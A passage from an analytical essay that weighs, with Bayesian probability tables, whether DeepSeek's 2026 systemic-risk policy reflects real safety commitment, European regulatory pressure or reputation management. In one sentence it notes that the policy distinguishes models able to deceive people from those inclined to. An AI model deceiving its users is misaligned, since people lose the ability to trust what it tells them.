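DeepSeek had motives for the last two. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea have blocked its app or barred it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. An American think-tank report, *Red Lines* (2026), called advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to national security and drew attention to its open weights. Five weeks before the policy appeared, Hodge's *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (2026) reported that regulators in several countries feared companies were taking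 on risks they did not understand by adopting cheap Chinese tools. In mid-November 刘's newspaper, Yicai, ran a headline about 31 investors in a DeepSeek funding round on the order of 100 billion yuan.

The bans explain the policy less well than they first seem to, because governments imposed them over how the app handles personal data, and the policy is about cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A company trying mainly to get its app back onto Australian government phones would have focused on personal data.

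DeepSeek's past practice is mixed, since it was slow to publish safety results but has disclosed some that made it look bad. In an earlier explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek wrote of reducing the risks of "improper use of the model", which attributes the danger to users, but its new policy also covers the model's own behaviour. According to 刘, the policy distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to.

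DeepSeek is the only source for the contents of its policy, and accounts of the policy agree on the main rules with small differences of emphasis. According to ifeng's summary in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the most capable models may "in principle" not be made open unless a safety margin is recorded, while ChinaTechNews described release as permitted if the margin exists. The rule is the same, but a reader of the first account would expect DeepSeek to withhold more models.

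For now, the policy is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Judging by Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro would probably have fallen into the lowest tier, which requires neither a committee vote nor a red-line analysis. The policy will require more if DeepSeek catches up with its rivals.

Past practice and the treaty record are reasons to start with a low probability for real change, say 20 per cent, with 40 per cent for each of the other two explanations. These starting probabilities already account for that history, so using it again as evidence would count it twice. The figures below are guesses at how likely each observation would be under each explanation.

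| Observation | Real change | Regulators abroad | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers nearly the same four risks as the European code | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| It requires tests without filters and separate approval for open weights | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek posted it quietly | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| It sets no numerical limits and promises no publication of safety margins | 60% | 80% | 90% |
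| Probability before this evidence | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability afterwards | 17% | 71% | 13% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The resemblance to the European code is the strongest evidence. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers can rely on its safety chapter to meet their legal duties for models with systemic risk. The title of DeepSeek's document also fits, since DeepSeek called it a "summary" and the code calls for companies in some cases to publish a summarised version of their safety framework. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, a consultant's commentary from September, noted that Europe's enforcement powers were already active.

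But DeepSeek's policy only partly matches the EU code. The code requires a company to assign four separate responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DeepSeek's ethics committee both supervises the policy and carries it out, according to ifeng. A lawyer writing only for EU regulators would probably have separated those two jobs, though a 12-page summary may leave out the details. The policy also borrows red-line categories from a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as ChinaTechNews reported, so DeepSeek's staff had read beyond the European rules.

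The rules on open weights are evidence against reputation management, because few customers or journalists would have noticed if DeepSeek had left them out. It could have published general principles and received much the same headlines. Sina Finance wrote that internet users had discovered the document, which suggests that the company made little effort to announce it. This is also evidence against reputation management, but it is weak, because a company watched so closely in China can count on someone finding a new page on its website.

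The table omits the date of DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek published it eight days after Concordia's unflattering report, two weeks after the news of its funding and four months into Europe's enforcement period, so a change of mind, a search for investors or concern about legal risk would each explain it.

Changing one guess at a time doesn't overturn the result. If the analyst ignores the resemblance to the European code, the probabilities become 24, 57 and 18 per cent. If a company writing for regulators had only a 30 per cent chance of including the rules on open weights, they become 26, 55 and 19. If both changes are right, they become 34, 40 and 26, and the analyst knows little more than before. The table also leaves out pressure from Beijing, which would predict many of the same things as pressure from Brussels and may account for some of the 71 per cent.

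Responding to regulators can make models safer. If DeepSeek tests its models without filters because a European official might ask for the results, it has still tested them. The reason for the tests matters because it indicates what DeepSeek will do with models that no foreign regulator examines.

### What to watch for

Heuer's last step asks which later events would separate the explanations.

| Later observation | Real change | Regulators abroad | Reputation |
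|---|---|---|---|
| A model card reports poor results from tests without filters | Likely | Possible, since regulators can receive them privately | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek runs the same tests on small models that fall outside Europe's systemic-risk rules | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The policy stays as strict after Brussels relaxes its rules | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| DeepSeek adds Concordia's findings to the model card of V4 Pro, which people can still download | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
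| DeepSeek loosens a rule without saying so, shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

Suppose the next model card does report poor results without filters, and that the chance of this was 60 per cent under real change, 30 per cent under pressure from regulators and 5 per cent under reputation management. The probabilities of the three explanations become 32, 66 and 2 per cent. This nearly rules out reputation management but leaves pressure from regulators as the leading explanation. If DeepSeek then reports the same tests for a small model that Europe's rules don't cover, and the chances of that were 60, 15 and 10 per cent, the probability of real change rises to 65 per cent. The most useful evidence therefore comes from releases that regulators don't cover and that are likely to attract less attention than the next flagship.

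ChinaTechNews expects that users abroad may find DeepSeek's most capable models available only through its servers. DeepSeek could withhold the weights for money and cite its safety policy as the reason, since it can charge for access to a model on its own servers and now has investors who will want a return. Observers would probably still take the decision as proof that the company had put safety first. ifeng lists other steps DeepSeek may take when it judges a risk unacceptable, such as pausing a release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability. A pause that also kept the model off DeepSeek's own paid service would be much harder to explain by profit.
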